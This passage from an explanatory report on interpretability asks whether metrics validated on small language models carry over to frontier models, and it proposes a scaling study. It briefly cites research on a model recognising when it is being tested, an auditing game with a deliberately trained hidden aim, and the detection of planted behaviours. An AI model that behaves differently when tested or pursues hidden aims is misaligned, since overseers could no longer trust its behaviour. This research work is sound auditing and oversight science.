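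Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each question they calculated the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". They then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded the change in log-odds, which they call the sentence's attribution. If a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, the log-odds are 2.20. If removing a sentence changes these to 60% and 40%, the log-odds fall to 0.41 and the attribution is 1.79.

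These two quantities need only output probabilities, so the researchers could compute them for closed models too. For the five models they ran themselves, they also measured internal activity. A sentence's attribution depends on how far removing it shifts the model's final internal state and how well that shift lines up with the direction that separates "true" from "false". The table shows how closely pairs of those five models agreed.

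| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.65 |
| Attributions of the sentences | 0.40 |
| Average attention to each part of the text | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal shift | 0.84 |
| Alignment of the shift with the answer direction | 0.20 |

Attention, which controls how much information a model draws from each part of the text, was very similar across models, but it typically explained less than 1% of the variation in another model's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion, because the signals that require access to a model's internals were the most stable and the least informative about what affected the answer. Two ways of summarising attention, averaging it and tracing it through the layers, were each stable across models but almost uncorrelated with each other, so they can hardly both measure what affects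 the answer.

Across all 11 models, the median r² was 0.72 for log-odds and 0.45 for attributions. Repeating the measurement gave an r² of at least 0.91, so noise doesn't explain the low value for attributions. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the r² for attributions fell to 0.17. The pattern was similar on other tasks, and agreement was higher for log-odds than for attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

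Chlenski and colleagues summarise this by saying that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why. Their follow-up makes the contrast less striking. Much of the agreement in log-odds came from the models giving the same answers, which separates the questions into two clusters. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", median agreement was 0.50 for log-odds and 0.43 for attributions. Among those whose correct answer was "false", it was 0.41 and 0.43. When both models were right, agreement was higher for attributions than for log-odds. The same pooling effect can inflate a trial-level R². Agreement on attributions is still low, but it is not clearly lower than agreement on answers once the comparison accounts for pooling.

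Average agreement also hides large differences between questions. The researchers used Qwen2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining questions, it was right 47% of the time. The pattern held for five other target models and when a Llama model replaced Qwen. But selecting the questions on which the open model was most confident did not help for any of the 12 pairs of open and target models.

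The experiments cover only questions with a fixed set of answers, and removing a sentence can leave an unnatural prompt. They compare the content of explanations between models rather than testing whether a metric ranks explanation methods correctly. They still undermine a common argument that a finding should carry over between two models because they behave alike or have similar internal statistics. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring agreement at the level of the claim, so someone who wants to transfer a claim about circuits would need to compare circuits, not just attributions.

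### What frontier developers have checked

Developers have access to the internals of their own models, and some have tested their tools on them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a replacement network to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers simple prompts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to identify Texas first and then Austin. The researchers checked this by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku was also the small model in Anthropic's range.

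Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 studied a more capable model and a question that matters for safety. Marks and colleagues also used a production-scale Claude model in their auditing game, but they had deliberately trained an aim into it.

These experiments show that particular tools can find something real in large models. They do not validate a metric, because the researchers did not score several methods and check whether those with higher scores gave more faithful explanations. Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 are also more than a year old, and developers have since changed how they train their models.

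### How strong is the case for transfer?

Some evidence suggests that capable models resemble one another, which would support transfer. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was the outlier in its predictions. The closest match across model families was between a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o, with an r² of 0.85. Some researchers believe that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. If so, a metric validated on a good mid-sized model might work on a frontier model even if results from tiny models don't carry over.

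Mechanisms have also carried over in some cases. Gao and colleagues found a weakness in a sparse model by studying its circuit, and the same weakness appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. In medicine, the relationship that Buyse and colleagues found in colorectal cancer trials gave acceptable predictions for three trials of drugs that the original trials had not tested.

A better argument is that some properties of a metric follow from its formula. Sparse probing ignores an SAE's decoder, so it cannot detect a broken decoder in a model of any size. An intervention on the original model tests that model directly, whatever its size. Failures that follow from the formula are therefore easier to generalize to larger models than successes are. This doesn't apply to every failure, since Gupta and colleagues suspected that gradient-based methods did badly on their small models because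 of how they had trained the models.

The evidence against assuming transfer is more direct. On analogy questions, the filler-token test worked well for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but did worse than chance for the larger versions, although failed edits may partly explain this. Circuit scores misranked a larger share of untied pairs in pretrained models than in InterpBench's, even though all of these models were small by current standards. Tools that detected planted behaviours did not help predict natural ones. None of these studies isolates the effect of size, but in each, changing the setting changed how well a metric or tool worked.

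A metric that works on a small model can fail on a larger one even if both models have the same mechanism. The explanation method may capture less of that mechanism in the larger model, or developers may have trained the method to score well on the metric. On present evidence, researchers have good grounds to reject a metric for frontier systems if it fails on small models for a reason that doesn't depend on size, but much weaker grounds to trust a metric because it passes on small models.

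### A study that would test it

The direct test is to repeat the same comparisons at several model sizes and hold out the largest. Qwen2.5, which runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, would be one suitable family. At each size, researchers would give the models the same known mechanisms or facts, apply the same pairs of explanation methods, and record which explanation scores higher on the metric and which is more faithful.

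Researchers would first have to check that the reference for the metric works at every model size. Training a transformer to follow a known program takes hours for a tiny network and may be impractical for a large one, so the larger models would probably need edited facts or planted behaviours instead. If an edit failed in the largest model, it would look like a failure of the metric. Planting each behaviour in more than one way would help to distinguish the two.

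About 100 comparisons per model size would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 75%. Pooling the sizes, however, would greatly understate the uncertainty about a new size. Suppose agreement averages 88% across five sizes, with 100 independent comparisons at each. Treating these as 500 interchangeable comparisons gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 91%, but that interval describes only the average for the five sizes tested.

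If agreement varies between the five sizes with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth is

$$88 \pm 2.78 \times 5 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 88 \pm 15$$

or roughly 73% to 100%. The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and reflects how little five sizes reveal about the variation. Even this interval assumes that the sixth size is no more unusual than the others, which is doubtful for the largest. A second or third model family would help more than extra comparisons at the same sizes.

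Researchers could also use data from each model size to inform estimates for the others, without assuming that all sizes behave the same. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* does this for five drug classes, using data from a review of 101 colorectal cancer trials. Because model sizes have an order, the statistical model could also include a trend across them.

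The researchers should publish their prediction for the largest model before anyone scores it, and state how large a score difference they would need to trust the metric. They should also compare the prediction with a simple rule, such as always choosing the newer method. To separate the effects of size and training, they could include versions of one model before and after reinforcement learning. If agreement fell after reinforcement learning but not as size increased, a metric would need to be validated again after each major change in training, even when the model had not grown.

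A successful prediction for a 72-billion-parameter model would still leave frontier models untested, and only their developers could run the tests. The developers could plant the same behaviours in copies of their largest models, run the comparisons internally and publish the agreement rates without releasing the models.
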